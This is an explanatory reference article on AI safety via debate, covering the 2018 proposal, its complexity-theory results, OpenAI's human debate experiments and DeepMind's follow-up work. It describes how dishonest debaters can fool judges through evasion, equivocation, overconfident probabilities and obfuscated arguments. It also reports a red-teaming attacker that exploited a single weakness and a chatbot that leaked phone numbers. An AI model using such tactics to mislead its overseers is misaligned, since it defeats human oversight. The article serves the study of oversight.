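# AI safety via debate and the researchers who carried it from OpenAI to DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

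## What is AI safety via debate, and who took it from one organisation to the next?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give honest answers to questions that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, normally a human, who picks a winner. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that honest argument wins more often than dishonest argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the first author, has since moved to DeepMind, then to the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models for dangers and does safety research), and in 2026 to a new nonprofit called Resolution. He stayed interested in debate throughout, though it was not always his main job.

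### Supervising work that people cannot check

Developers train many AI models on human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Irving (2019) described this method in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of talk slides, and sketched where it might fail. As long as the AI is weaker than a human, the reward a person would give stays close to the real worth of the behaviour. Somewhere past human level the two may diverge, because the person can no longer tell good work from work that looks good.

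How soon that happens depends on the task. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and an AI can learn those by imitation. They can't demonstrate a backflip in an odd robot body, but they can recognise a good one, so ratings still work. Ratings become unreliable when an answer's flaws are too subtle to notice without help. In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate work in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and wrong answers. They also mention a real, small-scale case in which an AI agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip that the human raters saw.

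Judges can also fail on tasks well within their abilities. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving mentioned an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of CVs that were identical except for the names. CVs with white-sounding names got more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. A second voice, which need not be a superhuman AI, might help by telling the recruiter to ignore the name and look at the experience.

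In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, Irving said that he and Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, had disagreed since 2018 or 2019 about how bad the problem will get. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew. Irving is much less confident of this, partly because of a DeepMind model he worked on around 2022. It mostly avoided racist remarks when answering factual questions, but after some training on poetry it would readily write racist poems. The interviewer objected that stronger models should carry lessons over better than that one did. Irving half agreed, but thought developers were relying on this too heavily. One old model is weak evidence either way, and more importantly, all the data so far comes from systems that people could still more or less supervise.

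*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that humans cannot check unaided. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight. Most of these methods use AI to help supervise. Irving's 2019 slides list debate alongside two closely related methods: amplification, in which a person judges an answer with the help of an AI's answers to smaller subquestions, and recursive reward modelling, which DeepMind proposed.

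### The debate game

The simplest version in the 2018 paper has two debaters and a human judge, and runs in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

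The judge also needs an instruction, and the paper suggests this one: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

In the paper's example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so at this point the judge would probably side with him. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

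The judge shouldn't rule early. After Bob's opening, the judge may have forgotten about passports, and after Alice's reply, the judge may not know that an expedited service exists. A ruling at either point would feel well founded but rest on incomplete information.

Alice also can't change her answer. If she responded to Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should lose, since Bali beats Alaska. In ordinary conversation this rule would be silly, because people are supposed to learn from each other as they talk. Irving and his co-authors accept it because they care about how debaters behave at the end of training, when each should already open with its best answer.

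So a debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out nearly everything else that bears on the question, such as Bali's beaches or the mild Alaskan summer. The authors defend this with a comparison to the board game Go. The best first move in Go depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, which no amateur could work through. But an amateur can watch two professionals play one game, count the score and get decent evidence about who played better. One path through the tree stands in for the whole tree, provided that both players are strong. If Bob never thinks of the expedited passport service, Alice's win says little about Bali. (For an idealised judge and perfect debaters, the paper turns this intuition into a theorem about PSPACE, a very large class of computational problems.)

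The debate is mainly a way to train the system. The two debaters can learn by self-play, as Go programs do, and after training the system can state its answer and stop after step 2. People don't have to judge every debate, because a model trained on their past verdicts can judge most of them. If a question involves something too big to read in full, such as a huge image or a long document, the debaters can show the judge small pieces of it. The judge then needs some guarantee that the pieces are genuine, because debating even a coin toss isn't useful if nobody shows the coin.

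### The central claim

All of this rests on one sentence in the paper: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Irving explained the thinking behind AI safety via debate to the Future of Life Institute with a debate about quantum computers. Two people who knew the subject argued before a judge who didn't about, roughly, whether a quantum computer could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to verify. A debater who lies about a definition loses at once, since the opponent can point to Wikipedia, so a liar has to drift away from the truth slowly. The honest debater's best reply is to ask which algorithm would do this. The liar can admit to having none, which looks bad, or invent one. An invented algorithm has a mistake somewhere, and with luck the honest debater can narrow the dispute to a line of algebra that the judge can check.

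The weak point is that the honest debater has to find the mistake, and nothing in the rules guarantees that it will. The authors call the claim empirical and say that it might hold in some settings and fail in others.

They also hope that in every equilibrium of the game, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by departing alone, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Training would then have to reach such an equilibrium and stay there. The resulting systems would also have to be about as capable as ones trained without any safety measures, or developers would have a reason to skip debate. Each of these hopes could fail even if lying really is harder than refuting a lie. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's 3 May announcement of the paper, described several of the risks. Self-play came with no theoretical guarantee, debating used more computation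 than simply answering, and people might be poor judges who believe whatever they want to believe.

Debate also largely leaves to other methods the question of whether a model will play a game of explaining itself at all, or ignore the game and deceive everyone. Irving, then at DeepMind, discussed this in an interview, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022). He said that some researchers work on that question, while he mostly assumes that models will roughly play along and tries to make the game as forgiving and powerful as possible. He expected a full solution to need both kinds of work.

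### Irving's four posts

Irving came to OpenAI from Google Brain, where he had co-led a project on proving theorems with neural networks. He moved to DeepMind sometime between mid-2019 and the start of 2021, a range inferred from several sources. Barnes and colleagues list him among the main researchers on OpenAI's debate work in the second half of 2019, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) puts his time at OpenAI at two years. The CV of Gleave, an AI safety researcher, lists an internship with Irving at DeepMind that began in January 2021.

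The later dates are more certain. In *Reflections on AISI*, a post about leaving the Institute, Irving writes that he left DeepMind in December 2023 and officially started his government job in April 2024. The Institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), announced the appointment on 5 February 2024 in a progress report titled *AI Safety Institute*.

| Organisation | Dates | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | by May 2018 to at least mid-2019 | Led the Reflection Team |
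| DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) | by January 2021 to December 2023 | Led the Scalable Alignment Team |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2024 to 2026 | Research Director, then Chief Scientist |
| Resolution | from June 2026 | Cofounder and chief scientist |

The Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, so older documents use that name. The abbreviation AISI covers both.

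The two company teams had much the same purpose. OpenAI's Reflection Team was meant to learn what people want by asking them questions, and to get answers they would still endorse "after reflection". In a 2022 job advertisement, DeepMind described the Scalable Alignment Team's task as getting very capable AI systems to do what humans want, even when people struggle to work out what that is. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that when he left DeepMind for the government post, he thought of it as setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy, so his move doesn't by itself show that the research moved with him.

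### What counts as survival

A *research agenda* here means a lasting question together with the methods and intermediate goals that a group pursues to answer it. Separating the question from the method is useful with debate because the method has changed a good deal. When Filan asked in 2022 what had happened to AI safety via debate, Irving said he was still doing it. He described the overall agenda as finding "the protocol for humans and machines discussing problems" that leads to answers people would endorse on reflection. The two-debater game of 2018 is one such protocol. His team had recently worked on getting a language model to back up its claims with quotations, an intermediate goal because a debate has to end in facts that a judge can check.

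This is a reasonable but rather loose way to describe a research programme. In the same interview, Irving said that debate in the most general sense is just the idea of models critiquing themselves. By that standard, a great deal of AI research counts as debate, and it would be hard for the agenda ever to end.

A researcher who changes employer alone makes an *individual move*, and several who change employer and keep working together make a *team move*. Irving's moves to DeepMind and to the Institute were individual moves, while the founders of Resolution include two other members of the Institute's Alignment Team.

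To judge whether an agenda has survived a move, four tests are useful. They are this reference's own, and not an established standard:

- Does the new employer give the agenda people and working time?
- Does work on it continue at the old employer?
- Do people with no tie to the founder take it up?
- Are the people working on it still pursuing the original question?

Irving told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers at AI companies tend to feel they have to stay because they think no one else is pursuing their agenda. He thought that many of them should leave for government, and that the company would probably take over their work "to some degree". If he is right, work on debate should have continued at OpenAI and DeepMind after he left.

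Some debate researchers have closer ties to the founder, Irving, than others. Beth Barnes ran important debate experiments at OpenAI, but Irving had hired her to run them, so her work is weak evidence that the idea appeals to people who have never met him. Work by a university group that tests the 2018 paper's idea with its own money is much better evidence.

The original question here is how a weaker judge can get trustworthy answers from AI systems that know more. Asking whether people still pursue that question avoids including work just because it uses the word "debate". Developers can have several models argue only to raise their score on a benchmark with known answers, which may be worth doing but has little to do with supervising systems that people can't check. A group can also drop the word and keep working on the problem. An agenda can pass some of these tests and fail others, for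 example if a new employer provides a large team that gradually drifts to a different question.

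## What did the work at OpenAI establish between 2018 and 2020?

The debate work at OpenAI began with a theorem about perfect debaters. The researchers then ran a small experiment on images and spent much of 2019 and 2020 studying human debates about physics. By the end, they had found a problem that arises because real debaters are imperfect.

### The PSPACE theorem

To make their comparison with Go precise, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that reads a statement and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. H must run in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use this as a stand-in for "fast enough to be practical". The debaters, unlike H, have unlimited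 computing power.

What H can settle depends on how many turns the debaters get.

| Turns | The answer to question q is yes if ... | Class of problems | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P | Supervised learning |
| Alice | some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Alice, then Bob | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A fixed number, n | the same pattern holds over n alternating statements | ΣₙP | Games of n rounds |
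| A number that grows polynomially with the length of q | the same pattern holds over that many statements | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

With no debaters, H has to find the answer itself. With one debater, Alice, H only has to check the solution she provides, which is often much easier. Solving a sudoku takes perhaps an hour, while checking the solution takes a minute. But if Alice claims that a plan has no serious flaw, she has nothing to show H that would prove it. Bob can show H a flaw if one exists, so a two-turn debate settles the matter. Bob's objection may itself be flawed, which Alice can point out in a third turn, and so on.

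Debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The proof takes two lines, because computer scientists already knew that alternating formulas like those in the table can express every PSPACE problem. Irving and colleagues read such a formula as a debate in which Alice picks each "some" and Bob picks each "every".

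Counting prime numbers shows how this works. A computer can quickly test whether a single number is prime. Counting all the primes up to 2ⁿ is much harder. There are 2ⁿ numbers to test, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. But a judge who can only add, subtract and test one number can find out whether Alice's count is right. Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6.

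1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says that there are 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. The judge checks that these add up to 7.
2. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob points to 9–16, which really contains 2 primes.
3. Alice splits that range, giving 1 prime to 9–12 and 2 to 13–16. Bob points to 13–16, which really contains 1.
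4. Alice gives 1 prime to 13–14 and 1 to 15–16. Bob points to 15–16, which contains none.
5. Alice now has to say that either 15 or 16 is prime, and picks 15. The judge tests it, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob.

That took four halvings. For numbers up to 2²⁰⁰ it would take 200, while calculating the total directly would take something like 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Wherever Alice hides the error, Bob can trace it to a single number. If she starts with the true count, there is no error for him to trace, so her best strategy is to tell the truth.

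Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy. They don't expect any trainable AI system to solve every PSPACE problem. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit the system if the debaters are strong enough.

It also assumes a judge who has limited time but never makes a mistake. Real people suffer from *belief bias*: they judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Because a debate follows a single line of argument, Bob's case may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. *AI safety via debate* suggests several remedies, such as majority votes among judges, but says that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough.

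Halving works well for checking a long simulation if each step follows with certainty from the one before. But if each step involves some randomness, a dishonest Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible while the end result is extremely improbable. Bob then can't point to a single step that is clearly wrong. The 2018 paper leaves this problem open.

### An experiment with six pixels

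The paper's one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a judge, an ordinary image-recognition network, to name a digit from 6 pixels picked at random from its strokes. The judge got 59.4% right, while one trained on 4 pixels got 48.2%.

They then showed two debaters the whole image and had them argue for different digits by taking turns revealing one pixel at a time. The debaters couldn't misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick pixels that made a 4 look like a 9. In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. In a harder version, the liar could change its answer during the debate and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

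| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar may change its story | Debate, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The honest player had an advantage, and much of it came from making the liar commit to one answer. When the liar could change its answer and the honest player had to move first, the honest player won 51.0% of 4-pixel games, barely better than with random pixels.

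The headline figures need careful interpretation. With the false digit fixed, the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, which should make the task easier. However, the experimenters tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge. The random pixels are also a weak baseline. An honest helper picking pixels with no opponent would presumably have beaten them too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from debate and how much from well-chosen evidence.

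The experiment provides even less evidence about debate as a way to train AI. The debaters were not trained. A search program tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. The experimenters also decided in advance which debater would be honest. Irving and colleagues deliberately let the debaters see more than the judge instead of making them cleverer, because in 2018 they had no AI system that could out-think people at most tasks. The experiment also had no human judge and no language, which is where they expected most of the difficulty to lie.

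The researchers built a website where people could play a similar game. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won, but this was informal play among people who knew the game.

### The case for social scientists

In 2019 no AI system could hold a proper debate in English. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed not to wait for one. People could play the debaters as well as the judge, which would turn the question of whether honesty wins into a social science experiment with no machine learning in it. (Amanda Askell was a colleague of Irving's at OpenAI.)

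Irving and Askell thought of debate as an amplifier, so they suspected that it works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. A judge who gives up biases when someone points them out could end up giving unbiased verdicts. A judge who likes hearing those biases confirmed would reward debaters for confirming them, and might do worse with a debate than without one. Irving and Askell admitted that the threshold was only an intuition, and that nobody knew which side of it most people fall on.

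Research on forecasting gave some hope that researchers could find or train "superjudges". The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals, year after year, and that a little training improves most people's forecasts. Machine learning researchers didn't know how to run a programme to find or train such judges, so they appealed to social scientists for help.

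The experiments would be awkward to design because the researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge can't guess. They also need people who lie well, since beating a clumsy human liar is little evidence that an honest debater could beat an AI that lies fluently. In the cat-and-dog game, a judge could ask both players to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible, and the human liar would struggle to invent them fast enough. Irving and Askell were therefore wary of running a full version of the game.

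They had also tried a few debates between experts. In one, on a question in theoretical computer science, even the layperson who sat in on the debate picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, the one about quantum computers described earlier, they let the judge interrupt with questions, and every judge who read the transcript picked the honest side. The two debates persuaded Irving and Askell that the rules matter a great deal, though they are hardly evidence that honesty wins.

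*AI safety needs social scientists* argued that a failure would be valuable too. It would give researchers time to switch to other methods, and it might be easier to believe than a success, since alignment would probably get harder as AI systems improve. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, which had the same title, said the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists to do it.

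### People debating physics

The experiments began in earnest in the second half of 2019, in a group at OpenAI called Reflection-Humans. Barnes and colleagues name Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving as the main researchers. Barnes had been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, Shane Legg.

At first, debaters exchanged free-form messages of up to 350 characters, and workers hired through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy with that of their guesses before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed. When the team brought in bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters, the debates still didn't work reliably.

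So the researchers set a new goal: judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. If honest debaters have the built-in advantage that the theory predicts, they should win far more often than dishonest ones under a good set of rules, and a team can see that without hundreds of judgements. Team members and a few contractors did most of the debating. They looked for a way to cheat, changed the rules to block it, and tried again.

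The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need hardly any mathematics but confuse most people. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team dropped a question about slinkies because none of them could find a convincing explanation for what happens, even though videos showed it clearly.

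In free-form debates, the dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with another question. The judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The two sides often just repeated their most persuasive points.

The team responded with *recursion*, in which each round examines one disputed part of the round before. Each debater sets out a position and two to four supporting claims, all within 250 characters, and then lists objections to the other side's claims. A debater can accept or challenge an objection, and one of the challenged objections becomes the whole subject of the next round. After a set number of rounds, the judge decides the last, narrow dispute, and its winner wins the debate. The procedure is much like that of the prime-counting game, with English sentences in place of numbers.

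Recursion also made it more useful for a dishonest debater to change the meaning of words. In a debate about an iceberg containing trapped air, the dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, which does displace more water after the air has gone, or the ice and air together, which doesn't. The dishonest debater could claim to have meant the ice alone if the honest debater disputed the extra displacement, and the ice and air together if the honest debater disputed the overflow. This is difficult to explain to a layperson in a couple of hundred characters.

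The team addressed this with *cross-examination*, which lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment it made the claim. The copy predates any later attack on the argument, so it can't tailor its answer to that attack. If it says it meant the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the overflow. If it says it meant the ice and air together, the honest debater attacks the displacement. If its answers differ when the question is repeated, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

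Developers can easily save a copy of an AI model, but they can't copy a human debater, so the team used an honour system instead. Whenever an answer came as a surprise, the players replayed the debate from the disputed statement.

Barnes said in 2021 on AXRP, Filan's podcast on AI safety research, that cross-examination was mostly not her idea. She had wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had once worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater without access to what came next in the debate.

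Cross-examination also strengthens the theorem. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, it expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems with exponentially long solutions. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination also helped in several of their physics debates, but they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

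The team kept adding rules in 2020. *Debate update*, a post by Barnes and Christiano dated 23 December, describes a dishonest debater who keeps steering the argument back to the same question so that it never ends. They deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate goes next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will recover those points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater with no real mistake to find will lose them.

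Barnes and Christiano also had to keep debaters from winning by overstating probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the liar wins 98 times out of 100. They switched to a scoring rule that heavily penalizes overconfidence. In the 2 cases where the claim is false, the honest debater had given that outcome a 2% chance and the liar only 0.01%, a 200-fold difference. Under the new rule, the liar's losses in those 2 cases outweigh the small gains in the other 98.

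### Obfuscated arguments

No change to the rules solved one problem, which came up in 2019 while Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was sure that, ignoring friction, the pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But a plausible argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, favoured one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the error.

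An *obfuscated argument* is a long, false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate. A liar might argue in 100 steps that a bridge design is safe. All the steps sound plausible, 99 of them are true, and the conclusion needs all 100. The honest debater has good reason to think that the bridge will fall down, perhaps from having seen many similar designs, but doesn't know which step is false. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, there is a 99% chance that the judge examines a true step and sides with the liar.

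Recursion doesn't help. If the liar splits the 100 steps into two halves, the honest debater has to guess which half contains the flaw, then guess again each time that half is split. Getting down to one step takes about seven guesses, and the chance of getting them all right is still only 1 in 100. In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half to choose because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power.

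The judge also can't just distrust long arguments, because the honest debater would then lose whenever the truth takes a long time to explain. If the honest debater gives a true argument in 100 steps, the liar can say that there must be a mistake in it somewhere, without knowing where. To the judge, this looks almost exactly like the bridge debate, where there was also a long argument, a vague complaint, and a spot check that found nothing wrong. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, the judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence about a single step to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

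Such arguments are also easy to build, at least in formal logic. Suppose the liar wants to prove F, which is false. The liar picks some unrelated statement A that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

A liar can defend a false statement F with two claims, "A" and "if A, then F", where A is a statement nobody has settled. The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, so exactly one is false, but nobody can tell which without settling A. The liar can then defend each claim the same way, using new unsettled statements, which gives four claims, one of them false. Seven rounds produce 128 claims, still with only one false. In physics debates, the liar similarly keeps adding plausible claims that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise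 have about an even chance of being true. After enough of these, the liar is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

The problem removes much of the theorem's appeal. The researchers had hoped that debaters could show an argument was sound, even if it was far too long to write out, by exploring only the parts that matter. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with limited debaters, people can trust only arguments that are small compared with the computing power used in training, or whose conclusions hold despite a few errors. In complexity theory terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from NEXP to MA, roughly the problems for which someone can write out a proof of manageable length and a judge can check it using some random choices. The debaters might then as well write out their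 whole arguments and let a model trained to imitate human judges look for mistakes.

How much this problem matters depends on how AI systems come to know things. An expert often reaches an answer quickly through concepts and instincts built up over years, and a step-by-step explanation for a layperson can be enormously longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* later made the same point about AI: a calculation that is short for the model may be far too long to write out in a form people can check. Debate will work poorly if most useful knowledge is like this, but the problem may be rare if models can usually find the weak step in a false argument.

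The experiments don't settle which is closer to the truth. Barnes told AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team did, and that they had not robustly shown that a dishonest debater can win this way. They wrote several obfuscated arguments, looked them over and judged that someone with practice could get good at arguing this way. She could sometimes sense that an argument about mechanics was fishy, but thought she wouldn't be able to in quantum physics. She was pessimistic herself but didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced.

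Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the problem still had no good solution and could affect any method of scalable oversight, although theorists have since designed protocols that avoid it under certain assumptions.

### Who did the work, and when Irving left

Barnes credits Irving with the idea of debate and Christiano with amplification. "AI safety via debate" (2018) reports that its authors found debate while trying to understand amplification better. Irving was still on the team in late 2019, when it devised cross-examination and encountered an early form of the obfuscated arguments problem. The team had published its write-up by February 2020, but it's unclear whether Irving was still at OpenAI by then.

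The full account of the problem, a post from December 2020, probably came after Irving had left OpenAI, since UKTN's figure of two years there would put his departure no later than about the middle of 2020. The post names Barnes and Christiano as the researchers, with substantial help from several others, including William Saunders and Joe Collman, and thanks Irving for comments on drafts. It also credits Irving and others with having pointed out years earlier that perfect play might take more computing power than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano added the finding that people arguing in plain English can often create this situation on purpose. By April 2021 Barnes was no longer working on debate, and Christiano was starting his own research organisation.

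## What became of debate during Irving's years at DeepMind?

At OpenAI, people had to play the debaters. By 2022, DeepMind had large language models that could at least attempt an argument, and Irving led a team that trained them. In July 2022, he told Filan he was "building up towards" debate but hadn't yet implemented the full system.

DeepMind researchers had already discussed debate in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a plan for training AI systems on learned human preferences. They found the pixel experiments promising but worried that lying might be harder than telling the truth only where statements are easy to check, and that people might not be able to judge debaters far better than they are at persuasion and deception.

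### The Scalable Alignment Team's plan

In a May 2022 hiring post, DeepMind explained how two of its safety teams divided their work. The Alignment Team ran many small projects at once, looking for ways to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. Irving's Scalable Alignment Team ran fewer, larger projects to try to make the most promising approaches work on the strongest models available. It was hiring cognitive scientists as well as machine learning researchers, much as Irving and Askell had urged in 2019.

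The post starts from the usual way to build a helpful model, which is to train it on text from the internet and then fine-tune it on human judgements. The judgements may be wrong, the model's reasoning may be hidden, and reasoning that works in one situation may fail in another. The team's plan had a part for each of these problems:

1. Help people supervise. Models should explain what they do, cite evidence, and argue against themselves when they are wrong.
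2. Make those explanations match the model's real reasoning, either by getting it to reason openly or by studying its internal workings.
3. Red-team the models, which means deliberately provoking them to find failures that don't show up in normal use.

The team thought no part would be enough on its own. A model trained only to explain itself could make a decision for one reason and then invent a better-sounding one. The real reasoning isn't much use to a supervisor if it fills terabytes. Readable, accurate explanations would still miss rare failures, and red-teamers need some way to tell what counts as a failure.

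Debate was the post's example of how to do the first part, but the team expected the final method to differ from pure debate in many ways. They thought the correct interpretation of the idea was "agents should critique themselves". They also expected the three parts to blur together. For example, cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues had added to debate at OpenAI, is partly red teaming because it lets one debater probe how the other would have answered in different circumstances.

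The PSPACE theorem is about a two-player game with strict rules, so it doesn't cover this broader version of debate, which includes models criticising themselves in general. But the broader version let the team change rules that seemed wrong. Irving told Filan that the 2018 paper, in which two machines talk and a human only gives a verdict, was "just not the right thing to do, obviously". Judges need to ask questions and say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood. He expected this to happen by itself in a well-designed game. A debater who has made good points could ask the judge whether she is winning, and change her approach if the judge is confused.

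Filan objected that this would also teach a dishonest debater how to manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he wouldn't feel safe relying on a malicious debater's poor understanding of people. He wanted the way the game works to make honesty win.

### GopherCite and checkable facts

The prime-counting game ended in a single number that the judge could check. Most questions can't be settled by arithmetic, and common knowledge is of limited help. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tried to give judges more evidence. Irving was one of the project's two supervisors.

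Their system, GopherCite, was a fine-tuned version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. It sent a question to Google Search, read the pages that came back, and wrote an answer with a supporting quotation. The software could prevent the model from making up quotations by restricting them to text that appeared on the page. Human raters decided whether the answer was a reasonable reply to the question and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the answer was true. A second model learned to predict the raters' preferences, and the researchers used its scores both to train GopherCite and to pick the best of several candidate answers.

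Raters found the best GopherCite answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. Human-written answers with human-chosen evidence scored 83.5% on the factual questions. When GopherCite could decline to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, its scores rose to 90% on the factual questions and 80% on the explanatory ones. Because there were so few questions, the margins of error are around six or seven percentage points.

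A supported answer can still be false. The researchers also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It would have struggled to give a better answer because few people write that the slogan isn't literally true.

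Menick and colleagues suggested that debate could remedy some of these weaknesses. If a model cites one study and leaves out several failed attempts to replicate it, an opponent could quote the failures. An opponent would also help with negative claims. No short quotation proves that no US president was ever an AI researcher, but the claim looks much more plausible if an opponent trying to refute it can't name one. Claims about statistics, such as how many Wikipedia articles on plants contain the word "foam", would need something stronger.

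Irving had another reason for letting people ask about anything. At OpenAI he had worked on summarising articles, partly because he expected that a judge would only need to look at the article. But a good summary may explain jargon or convert a currency, which requires information from outside the article. He told Filan that the next steps were to let a model use several quotations and then to let an opponent answer with different ones.

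### Language models that attack other models

Debaters learn by playing against each other, so debate also needs a model that is good at finding another model's mistakes. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one copy of Gopher write questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A smaller model trained to recognise offensive language then checked the chatbot's replies.

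The simplest version worked surprisingly well. The researchers prompted the attacking model with the words "List of questions to ask someone" until it had generated half a million questions. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies as offensive, or 3.7%. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for provoking offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%. But the attacker had mostly learned to ask one kind of question, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The half million simple questions also drew out 1,709 replies that repeated passages from the training data, and questions about contact details got the chatbot to give out real people's phone numbers.

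Perez and colleagues presented this as a way to find harmful behaviour before users do. Irving made the connection to debate, describing the method to Filan as a first, very primitive example of self-play. Only the attacker learned, while the chatbot stayed the same. The paper suggests training both together as a future step, which would be closer to debate.

Even then, some important parts of debate would be missing. The attacker only had to provoke a bad reply, whereas a debater has to explain to a judge why a reply is bad. The classifier also had to recognise the bad behaviour unaided, and debate is meant for cases where the judge can't. The "invisible" questions are a small warning that a debater trained to win might find one weakness in its judge and exploit it repeatedly.

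### Sparrow

All of this training depends on human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Gleave and Irving tried to reduce the number needed by having the model that predicts ratings estimate its own uncertainty, so that people would only rate the cases that would teach it most. The usual method is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ, but ten copies of DeepMind's largest models would have been too expensive. Less expensive versions of the method didn't work well, and Irving called the project a partial negative result.

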